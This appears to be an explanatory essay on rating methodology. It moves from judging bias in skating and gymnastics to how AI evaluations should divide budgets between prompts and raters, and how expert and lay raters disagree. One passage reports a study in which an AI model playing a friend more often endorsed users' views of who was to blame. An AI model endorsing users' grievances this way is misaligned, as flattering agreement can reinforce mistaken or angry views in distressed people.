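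When marks are public, outsiders can look for bias. Dumoulin and Mercier did so in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, after the ISU suspended two Chinese judges suspected of favoring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. In American professional basketball, a well-known study found racial bias among referees, and later research found that the bias had disappeared, probably because of the publicity. There is no similar before-and-after estimate for the end of anonymous judging in skating.

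The gymnastics federation monitors judges through its Judge Evaluation Program. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) rebuilt the program's statistics using data from 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016. They started from the observation that judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error was 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 but only 0.09 for one worth 9.5. An error of 0.2 points is therefore well within the normal range for the weaker routine but far outside it for the stronger one.

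Their marking score therefore divides each error by the typical error for a routine of that quality:

m = (judge's mark − median of the panel) / typical error

A judge's overall score, M, is the square root of the average of m² across all the routines they judged. It is 0 for a perfect judge and about 1 for an average one. The program flags any mark that differs from the median by more than 2 × M × the typical error and by more than 0.1 points. For a routine worth 9.0, with a typical error of 0.15, the limit is 0.18 points for a precise judge with M = 0.6 and 0.45 points for an erratic one with M = 1.5. The limit depends on each judge's own record because a judge's precision doesn't show whether they are honest or unbiased.

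About 5% of marks exceed the limit. If errors were normally distributed, 4.6% would exceed it without any cheating, so most of these marks probably reflect honest mistakes. The federation treats large discrepancies as a reason to review the video rather than as proof of bias.

Bias is easier to see in averages over many marks. Heiniger and Mercier found that judges in men's artistic gymnastics favored compatriots by 0.43 of a typical judging error, and by 0.68 among the top eight finalists. The figures for women were 0.28 and 0.55. They found no bias in trampoline or acrobatic gymnastics, and judges did not mark down their compatriots' closest competitors in any discipline. The 0.43 is close to the 0.45 that Zitzewitz found in skating, though the two measures differ slightly. Skating's worse reputation may therefore be due more to how the other judges react and who chooses the panel than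 to more partisan individual judges.

Zitzewitz estimates that it takes 20 to 25 performances to confirm a bias of this size. Judges rarely mark compatriots (about 2% of marks in artistic gymnastics), so confirming an individual case can take years.

The method's main weakness is that it compares each judge with the panel's median, so it can't detect an error that most judges share. In the 2002 pairs event, a majority of the judges favored the Russians, so the median judge would have been one of them and the four who disagreed would have looked biased. Zitzewitz says earlier studies of skating had a related problem, because comparing a judge with the rest of the panel understates a skater's advantage when the other judges have agreed to help.

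Monitoring can also encourage conformity. Cheng and Gonzalez's *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating* cites 2008 research by Lee suggesting that skating judges avoid unusual marks because those who deviate widely lose future assignments. Dropping raters from an AI evaluation for disagreeing with the majority creates the same incentive. If the reviewers don't know the original panel's marks, video review is a better standard because it doesn't depend on that panel.

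Mercier and Heiniger also tested whether judges chosen by the federation were more accurate. In most disciplines, the federation added these "reference judges" to each panel and gave their marks extra weight if they differed greatly from the other judges' marks. Central appointment may remove a conflict of interest, but the reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary panel members, and in some disciplines they were worse.

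### The ice dance dispute of 2026

Ice dance produced the main judging dispute of the February 2026 Olympics. In the free dance, the French judge Jezabel Dabouis put Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France nearly eight points ahead of the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates (Reuters, 2026, *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash*). The French couple won gold by 1.43 points (Li, 2026, *Chock and Bates win silver amid growing debates surrounding figure skating scoring*). Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without Dabouis's marks. Almost 17,000 people signed a petition for an investigation, but the ISU said it had full confidence in the scores and that a range of marks was normal.

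One judge can change the score even though the highest and lowest marks don't count. Suppose that eight judges give a quality 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75 and 9.00. If the ninth gives 8.50, the trimmed mean is 8.50. If the ninth gives 9.50, that mark is dropped, but the 9.00 now counts and the trimmed mean rises to 8.57. An ordinary average would have risen to 8.61, so trimming removes only about a third of the effect. If a judge is generous on every element and quality, many such small gains can add up.

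The eight-point gap doesn't prove that Dabouis was biased. Judges can honestly disagree, and in a contest this close, removing a different judge might also have changed the winner. A similar gap in favor of French couples across many competitions would be much stronger evidence of bias, and outsiders can check for that pattern now that the marks are public.

In June 2026 the ISU announced a system that ranks judges by accuracy, consistency and fairness. Slater (2026), in *ISU Congress 2026*, reports that the system uses three seasons of data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges, and that the ISU will use the rankings to appoint judges for the next World Championships. In July the ISU (2026) confirmed Emilie Billow as its first Head of Officials for figure skating, responsible for training, evaluating and appointing officials. These changes could bring skating closer to ski jumping,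 where judges are appointed centrally. The effect will depend on whether federations keep choosing the candidates, and on whether "accuracy" means more than agreeing with the panel.

The ISU is also discussing internally whether to let skaters contest their marks. Leena Laaksonen, who chairs its technical committee for singles and pairs, said in October that the idea needed wider consultation (Lenta.ru, *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей*, 2026). Skaters can currently protest only arithmetic errors. *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* (Broken Ice) mentions a quadruple twist that officials wrongly entered as a triple. The coach Carol Lane proposes one challenge per program, decided by an independent panel that sees only the disputed element. The commentator Jackie Wong worries that teams would make frivolous requests.

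Such challenges would correct real mistakes, but mostly in the technical calls, where Zitzewitz found no national advantage. The advantage was in the marks for execution and the broader qualities, which a second panel can't check against a fixed answer. Similarly, an AI developer could usefully contest a rater's claim that a model's answer contains a false date, but an appeal against a rater's taste would only replace that rater's opinion with someone else's.

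## How should an evaluation divide its budget between prompts and raters?

At a skating event, the same judges mark every skater, so each judge's taste affects the whole ranking. AI developers can choose how to divide ratings among people and prompts. With money for 1,000 ratings, they can ask one person to rate 1,000 prompts, ten people to rate the same 100 prompts, or a thousand people to rate one prompt each. These designs may cost about the same, but the error variance of their results can differ by a factor of fifty.

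### Three sources of error

Suppose again that raters score the gap between two models' answers to each prompt. The error in the average gap depends on three variances. Vp is the variance in the true gap across prompts, Vr is the variance in how much raters favor one of the models, and Ve is the remaining variance, including slips.

If K raters all rate the same N prompts, the error variance of the average gap is

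Vp/N + Vr/K + Ve/(NK)

A rater's general harshness cancels out of the gap between two models' scores. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the formula for a single model's score. The formula for the gap has the same form, but each variance is twice as large.

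The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 ratings when Vp is 0.20, Vr is 0.05 and Ve is 0.75.

| Design | From prompts | From raters | From the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, all by one rater | 0.0002 | 0.0500 | 0.00075 | 0.051 |
| 100 prompts, all by the same ten raters | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.00075 | 0.0078 |
| 20 prompts, all by the same fifty raters | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.00075 | 0.0118 |
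| 1,000 prompts, each by a different rater | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 0.0010 |

The first and last designs both have 1,000 prompts with one rating each. They differ only in the number of raters, and the standard error falls from 0.23 points in the first to 0.03 in the last.

A design's description therefore needs to include the number of different raters as well as K. If m people share the work equally, raters contribute Vr/m to the error variance, however many ratings each prompt gets. When ten people split 1,000 prompts between them, the total error variance is 0.0060, compared with 0.0078 when the same ten all rate the same 100 prompts. Splitting the 1,000 prompts among a hundred people lowers it to 0.0015. Recruiting 900 more would reduce it by only another 0.0005, which is unlikely to be worth the effort.

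*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that a model's average score has the lowest variance when every rating goes to a different item. The proof assumes that scores on different items are independent, which is reasonable with many raters but not when one person supplies all the scores. The single-rater design is the worst of the four in the table.

The rater part can also disappear if the developer cares only about the people on the panel. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models as raters, advises treating the raters as fixed when the evaluator has a specific set in mind. Similarly, a law firm that wants a tool for its six partners can ask all six and ignore Vr. A company with thousands of customers must still account for Vr, because its raters represent customers it did not ask.

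### Single ratings in machine translation

The best direct evidence for rating each item only once comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, and a formula turned the type and severity of the errors into a score. Seven translators rated 15 English-German systems and six rated 13 English-Chinese systems, with three translators for each document.

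They used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and measured how often one study confirmed another. The second study confirmed the first if it ranked every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

The variance formula predicts this. Both designs used the same total number of ratings and the same small pool of translators, so the rater and residual parts of the variance were about the same in each. Halving the number of documents doubled the prompt part. The result supports one rating per item, but it doesn't show that six or seven raters are enough. All the simulated studies drew on the same few translators, so a preference that most of them shared would have appeared in every study.

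Who rated which translation mattered even more. Stability roughly doubled for English-German when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, compared with assigning translations freely. Under free assignment, a system can score higher just because a lenient rater rated most of its output. Suppose raters' strictness has a variance of 0.5. If ten people rate only the first model and ten others rate only the second, strictness adds 0.5/10 + 0.5/10, or 0.10, to the error variance of the gap between the models' scores. That is about twice the total error variance for the worst design in the table. Using the same prompts for both models also helps, because a hard prompt then lowers both scores.

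Riley and colleagues got contradictory results on how to share out the work. Equal shares made the English-German rankings more stable, while the English-Chinese rankings were more stable when a few translators did most of the rating. Levels of agreement suggest why. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, runs from −1 to 1:

| Average tau between two translators | English-German | English-Chinese |
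|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking systems on all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English-Chinese translators disagreed more about individual documents but less about which systems were best overall. Their Ve was larger and their Vr smaller, so it mattered little which of them did most of the work. A developer rarely knows in advance how raters will disagree, so giving them equal shares of the work is safer. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

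### Studies that call for more ratings per item

A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology appears to have reached the opposite conclusion. Their work builds on a simulator that Shira Wein and colleagues published in 2023. The simulator creates ratings from a large imaginary population, along with two imaginary models. Model A answers exactly as people do, and model B does the same with some noise added. Since A is better by construction, a good evaluation should detect the difference.

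In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to real datasets, including one of offensive tweets and one of toxic comments. They found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. One was mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average rating of an item and people's average rating. With 1,000 items, a significant difference on this measure required at least 25 raters per item.

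Adding items helped more when the comparison counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If a more precise estimate puts A's error at 0.11, A's average error changes, but A still wins the item. Extra ratings of that item therefore add little to a count of wins.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reveal a difference between the models. They tried up to 500 ratings per item on simulations of five datasets, using two main ways to score a model. In the first, the model's most common label had to match the majority label. In the second, the share of the model's responses in each category had to match the shares among people, a measure known as total variation. The number of ratings per item that worked best is in brackets:

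| Dataset | Majority label | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two ratings per item were best for majority labels on four of the five datasets. The best number for measuring the spread of opinion was always 40 or more. A single rating can't show whether 60% or 90% of people find a comment toxic. If the true share is 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 20 percentage points with five ratings and about 5 with a hundred.

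The usual compromise of a few ratings per item did badly whether models were compared on majority labels or on the spread of opinion. In simulations based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, model A beat model B 86% of the time on either measure when each item had one rating. With ten ratings per item, it won 65% of the time on majority labels and 77% on the spread of opinion. The spread-of-opinion figure recovered to 87% only with 250 ratings per item.

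These results are a poor guide to how many items an evaluation needs, though. A budget of 250 ratings with 240 per item covers only one tweet. That can work in the simulator because model B has the same proportion of noise mixed into every item, so almost any item can reveal its weakness. Real models often fail on particular kinds of prompts, so Vp is larger and a handful of items could easily miss the failures. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that other kinds of noise remain to be explored.

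### What happens when raters keep their habits

The simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice most raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. Three datasets had enough ratings and recorded who gave them:

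- DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one. *DICES Dataset* (2023) explains that its creators collected so many ratings per conversation in order to study how views of safety vary between groups of people.
- The Stanford toxicity dataset contains 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. The same raters worked through a batch of 20 comments together.
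- D3code contains 4,554 texts, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

They repeatedly drew items and raters from the real data instead of generating ratings from a fitted distribution. One draw served as the human standard. For model A, they kept the same items and drew new raters. They did the same for model B, but changed some of the responses at random. After 1,000 repetitions, they calculated a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a large advantage for A if the two models were equally good. They counted a value below 0.05 as detecting the difference.

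They drew the raters in three ways. The first method used one set of raters for every item, which preserved each person's habits. The second chose raters separately for each item, which did not preserve those habits. The third kept the same raters within each batch, as in the original toxicity study. The table compares the smallest budgets that worked when the noise setting was 0.3.

| Dataset and measure | Habits ignored | Habits tracked |
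|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, spread of opinion | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.009 |
| Toxicity, spread of opinion | 500 ratings, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

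Ignoring raters' habits made the evidence look stronger than it was. When the analysis accounted for them, the p-values on DICES rose but the budget needed stayed the same. On the toxicity data, the budget needed for majority labels rose roughly fivefold. Only a few budgets were tested, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anything from about twofold to tenfold.

The problem was worse when the models were closer. At a noise setting of 0.2, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference with majority labels on DICES if raters' habits were ignored, but even 50,000 were not enough if habits were tracked. This fits the variance formula, since adding conversations does not reduce the error from a fixed set of raters.

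DICES tests large panels better than the toxicity dataset because it has 123 real ratings for each conversation. The toxicity dataset has only five per comment, so a simulated panel of twenty repeats the same few ratings. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. The toxicity data may therefore understate the benefit of more ratings per item.

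### Why the advice conflicts

Riley's study had translators score each system's output and tested whether a repeat evaluation would rank the systems in the same order. The Google and Rochester researchers had people label a text and tested how closely a model's labels matched. Noisy scores on single items do little harm to a ranking, but comparing a model with the range of human opinion on each item requires measuring that range first.

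Even within translation, the answer depends on the goal. Riley and colleagues cite 2015 research by Yvette Graham and colleagues, who concluded that scoring a single translated segment accurately takes at least 15 ratings from non-experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) likewise warns that a stable leaderboard does not show that the labels on single items are reliable.

Majority labels are the least settled case. Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing *Forest vs Tree* in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise collecting more items when the aim is to match the majority. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling old ones. But in the newer study, which used real ratings, majority labels worked best with 40 ratings per item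 on DICES and 100 on D3code, even when habits were ignored. *Forest vs Tree* had found that one and two ratings per item were best for the same datasets. The two studies generated their data differently, and it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. A developer using majority labels should therefore rely on a pilot rather than assume that either more items or more ratings per item will work better.

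| Goal | Where to spend more |
|---|---|
| Put models in order | More prompts, with many different raters |
| Match the majority label | Depends on the data; test it in a pilot |
| Match the spread of opinion | Tens of ratings per item |

### How many raters does a leaderboard need?

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian speech systems, collected over 120,000 pairwise votes from 1,915 native speakers of ten languages. The raters compared seven text-to-speech systems on 5,357 sentences. The researchers then tested how large a sample was needed to reproduce the full ranking with a rank correlation of at least 0.95.

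With seven systems, about 100 raters were enough, and with five systems about 200. Five systems needed more raters because the target is stricter for a short list. Swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a ranking of seven and to 0.90 in a ranking of five. With 200 raters, the ranking settled at about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and about 500 for three.

The ranking of the systems stabilized with fewer raters than their scores did. With 100 raters and seven systems, the 95% intervals averaged about 21 points wide. With all 1,915 raters, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS led ElevenLabs v3 by 72 points, while ElevenLabs led Sonic 3 by only 5, a statistical tie. A hundred raters can therefore show that Gemini is ahead but can't separate the next two.

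These numbers depend on how far apart the systems are. The last-placed system, IndicF5, won only 19% of its comparisons, so almost any sample would put it last. *Whose Gold?* likewise attributes the stability of six-model leaderboards mostly to the gaps between the models. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will probably need more raters than this study did.

### Planning from a pilot

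A developer can use a small pilot, rather than borrowed rules, to decide how to divide the budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) demonstrates this on multiple-choice questions for AI models. In a pilot of 30 questions, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. The budget therefore went first to the remaining 170 questions, and then to different wordings of the instructions. Repeating the same calls or stopping once the questions ran out would have wasted money. Dividing the budget this way roughly halved the error.

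For human raters, the pilot should have everyone rate the same prompts, even if the main study won't. Suppose ten people each compare two models on 50 prompts. The developer calculates each rater's average gap and each prompt's average gap. What these averages can't explain gives Ve. The other two variances follow by subtraction:

Vr = variance of the raters' averages − Ve/50

Vp = variance of the prompts' averages − Ve/10

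If Ve is 0.75, the raters' averages have a variance of 0.065, and the prompts' averages have a variance of 0.275, then Vr is 0.05 and Vp is 0.20, as in the first table.

The next decision is the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be about 0.2/2.8, or 0.071, which is a variance of 0.0051. With N prompts, K ratings per prompt and m different raters who share the work equally, the design must satisfy

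(Vp + Ve/K)/N + Vr/m ≤ 0.0051

With one rating per prompt, the number of prompts depends heavily on the number of people:

| Different raters | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 9,300 |
| 25 | 307 |
| 50 | 232 |
| 100 | 207 |

Going from ten raters to 25 saves about 9,000 ratings. Going from 50 to 100 saves only 25.

However, a pilot with ten raters measures Vr imprecisely. If raters' preferences are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.20. If the true value were 0.20, a panel of 25 could not reach the target with any number of prompts, a panel of 50 would need about 860 prompts, and a panel of 100 would need 307. Recruiting more raters than the pilot's best estimate suggests is therefore sensible, especially since splitting the same number of ratings among more people often costs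 little extra.

The best K for a ranking depends on what prompts cost. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as rating it, the cheapest design has

K = √(c × Ve/Vp)

With the pilot's figures, K is about two when a prompt and a rating cost the same. It rises to about six when a prompt costs ten times as much as a rating, as it might if a specialist has to write the prompt. When prompts cost almost nothing, one rating each is best. Extra ratings also make sense when a developer has used every available prompt or wants reliable judgments of individual answers.

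The main study should record who gave each rating, so that the developer can check the pilot's estimates and correct for a change of raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a program in which reviewers scored an AI agent's work in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batches and reviewers' identities together explained 16.2%. Reviewers differed mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether a video had frozen. If a strict reviewer had replaced a lenient one, the agent would have seemed to get worse. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches.

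## When do experts and lay raters disagree about AI output?

Using many lay raters does not show whether experts would agree with them. When the two groups disagree, the lay raters may have different preferences or may just be careless.

Win rates help to distinguish random voting from systematic disagreement. Suppose experts choose model A over model B 80% of the time. Lay raters who share the experts' taste but vote at random on some items will choose A less often, but still more than half the time, because random votes move a win rate towards 50% and never past it. If lay raters choose A only 40% of the time, they have a different preference or share a mistake.

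### Translators and crowd workers

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues reported that their machine translation system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank human and machine translations of part of the same material. Both groups ranked the human translation higher. Its lead was 1.05 points among the professionals and 0.38 among the researchers, where it was not statistically significant. The researchers also agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.25), so noise alone could explain the smaller lead in their rankings.

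Ratings depended on how much text the raters saw as well as on who the raters were. When professional translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. When they read whole documents, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. Experts, like lay raters, can miss errors when they aren't shown the text that would reveal them.

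In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations from the 2020 evaluation by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They subtracted five points for most major errors and one point for most minor ones. WMT's own raters were crowd workers for Chinese-English and a mix of researchers and translators for English-German. The rankings based on the professionals' markings had a low correlation with WMT's for English-German and a negative one for Chinese-English.

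The clearest disagreement was over a German translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible. The professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine translation, while WMT's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

WMT used a different method as well as different raters, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The two groups' published rankings are very similar for English-German, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, but tau is only about 0.2 for Chinese-English. The crowd barely distinguished between the Chinese-English translations. Its average scores for all ten lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so small errors could easily change their order. The professionals ranked both human translations at the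 top, while the crowd ranked one second and the other seventh.

Error marking has since become standard. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), WMT campaigns treat MQM, the method Freitag and colleagues used, and Error Span Annotation as their gold standards. In Error Span Annotation, raters mark errors without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still relied on professionals who followed guidelines adapted from the 2021 study. In WMT's 2026 evaluation, 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, and no one supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations (*In the Blind*, 2026).

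Raters who use the same annotation method can still differ in how many errors they notice. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had found, while the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. A separate set of annotations made with Error Span Annotation covered 52% of the errors the translators found, so the method can't fully explain the gap. However, some of the translators' extra marks may be matters of opinion, and anyone who marks more text will cover more of other people's marks.

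### Readers with and without writing degrees

Unlike a translation, a passage of fiction has no source text to check it against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors.

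The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own passages. Participants chose the better-written passage or, with the author's original beside the pair, the one closer to the author's style. In one condition, the models worked only from a prompt with style descriptions and 20 sample excerpts. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The study collected 10,920 judgments.

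Its main measure is an odds ratio, the odds of readers choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of their choosing the human one. A value above 1 favors AI. If readers choose AI with probability p, the odds ratio is

(p / (1 − p))²

These odds ratios are the square of the odds that raters prefer AI, so they make the preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a win rate of 74%, or odds of less than three to one. The table gives AI's approximate win rate in brackets.

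| Passages and question | Odds ratio, MFA writers | Odds ratio, general readers | Kappa, MFA writers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

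On quality, prompted AI won 57% of the general readers' votes but only 27% of the writers' votes. Random votes alone can't explain this gap, because they would have moved AI's win rate towards 50%, not past it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 1.53 to 2.15, also excludes an even split. Readers slightly favoured AI text in a blind quiz by *The New York Times* that the paper cites, too, with 54% of more than 86,000 preferring it.

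On style, however, general readers split almost evenly between prompted AI and the human writers. This could mean that they couldn't judge style at all, or that they had real preferences that canceled out.

Kappa measures how much readers agree on individual pairs beyond chance, so a kappa of 0.08 is compatible with a real overall preference on quality. If every reader had a 57% chance of choosing AI on every pair, kappa would be zero, but thousands of votes would still reliably show a lean towards AI. The size of the general readers' panel also largely made up for their low agreement. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair in this condition. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the panel reliability is about 0.68 for the writers and about 0.62 for the general readers, so the two panels preferred opposite sides despite being almost equally reliable.

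After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though general readers did so by a wider margin on both questions. The writers probably changed their preference partly because the text no longer looked machine-made. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, writers chose a passage less often when the detector rated it as more machine-like, and general readers showed this tendency much less. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the writers' tendency to reject machine-like passages.

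This leaves some doubt about what the writers' expertise consisted of. They may have rejected clichés as bad writing, or they may have recognized AI text and marked it down because it competed with their peers' work. They also earned $75 to $100 for ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the groups may have differed in effort. The change after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the two conditions covered different sets of authors and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. All three models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence about readers than about the quality of current AI fiction.

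### Crowd workers see more empathy than experts do

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a crowd rate the support that people offered in 200 text conversations about personal problems. The raters answered 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. Between the crowd and the experts' median rating it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its figures for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.)

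Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. An evaluator could subtract a constant bias, but the crowd also interpreted the conversations differently. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter wrote "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers gave it four different labels, and only one of them called it dismissive.

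The gap between crowd workers and experts was small where raters could look for something definite in the text. The two groups reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a response expressed warmth or concern, but only 0.12 on whether it dismissed emotions. Averaged crowd ratings still agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other. One set of crowd workers fell short of that level even after an hour of training, although each conversation in that set had only one crowd rating.

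These disagreements count against the crowd only if the experts' ratings are the right standard. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people seeking support. The crowd agreed with those ratings more closely (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). A developer who wanted to know whether users felt understood would have learned more from the crowd than from the experts.

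Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers' scores could match those of people who have just received help because both groups are generous, even if they noticed different things. The people who received help may give high scores out of politeness. Weighted kappa falls when one group scores consistently higher than another, so generosity alone could produce part of the difference. A correlation would ignore how high the scores are overall and show whether the crowd had also identified which responses made people feel better.

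### What users like and what clinicians notice

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured separately how much people liked a response and what the response did. They gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two AI judges, which the researchers checked against two clinically trained raters, scored three kinds of behavior:

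- Soothing comforts the user and treats their feelings as understandable.
- Reframing offers another way to see the situation.
- Endorsing agrees with the user about what caused the problem or who is to blame.

Telling the model to act as a friend or a therapist made its responses more soothing. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did without instructions. The therapist role had the opposite effect. Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement could sound kind while strengthening an angry or mistaken view of events.

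In a separate experiment, 94 American adults each read one post and its three responses. They rated helpfulness from 0 to 4 and looked for the same behaviors. Average helpfulness was 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, close enough to count as equal by a standard the researchers had set in advance. A developer relying on these ratings would see no reason to prefer either role and would not learn that they differed in how often they endorsed the user's view.

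Lay raters also struggled to find endorsement when asked to look for it. By majority vote, they identified 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both clinically trained raters had found, and they correctly reported no endorsement in 86% of the cases where both clinically trained raters had found none.

This looks like a difference between lay and clinical judgment, but noise could explain it. When two panels measure exactly the same thing, the correlation between their averages should be about

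√(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

A single lay rater's reliability on endorsement was only 0.08, so an average of three has a reliability of about 0.21. The two clinical raters agreed with a kappa of 0.40, so their average has a reliability of about 0.57. If both groups were judging the same thing, their averages should correlate at about √(0.21 × 0.57), or 0.34. The actual agreement was 0.41, no worse than expected. For soothing, the same calculation predicts about 0.68, but the actual agreement was 0.53, so the two groups may judge soothing somewhat differently.

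The calculation is rough because it treats different agreement statistics as interchangeable and the 95% interval for the clinical raters' kappa is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, the lay raters may have had much the same idea of endorsement as the clinicians but been poor at spotting it. If so, their misses are a different kind of problem from the equal helpfulness ratings, which would not reveal endorsement even if they were more precise.

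The study also doesn't show that endorsement harmed anyone. Chi and colleagues did not follow users to see how they felt later, and someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they were. The lay raters were judging advice to strangers, and people in distress might value the same responses differently.

### Expertise depends on the task

A degree or job title doesn't reliably show who will judge well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to tell AI-written articles from human ones. Four people who never used AI models, or never used them for writing, labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5.

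Five people who often used AI for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones on the same test. They had received no training or feedback. Russell and colleagues found one of them by chance in a first group of five, then recruited four others with similar habits. All four did well, so the habit probably mattered, not just individual talent. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to avoid detection.

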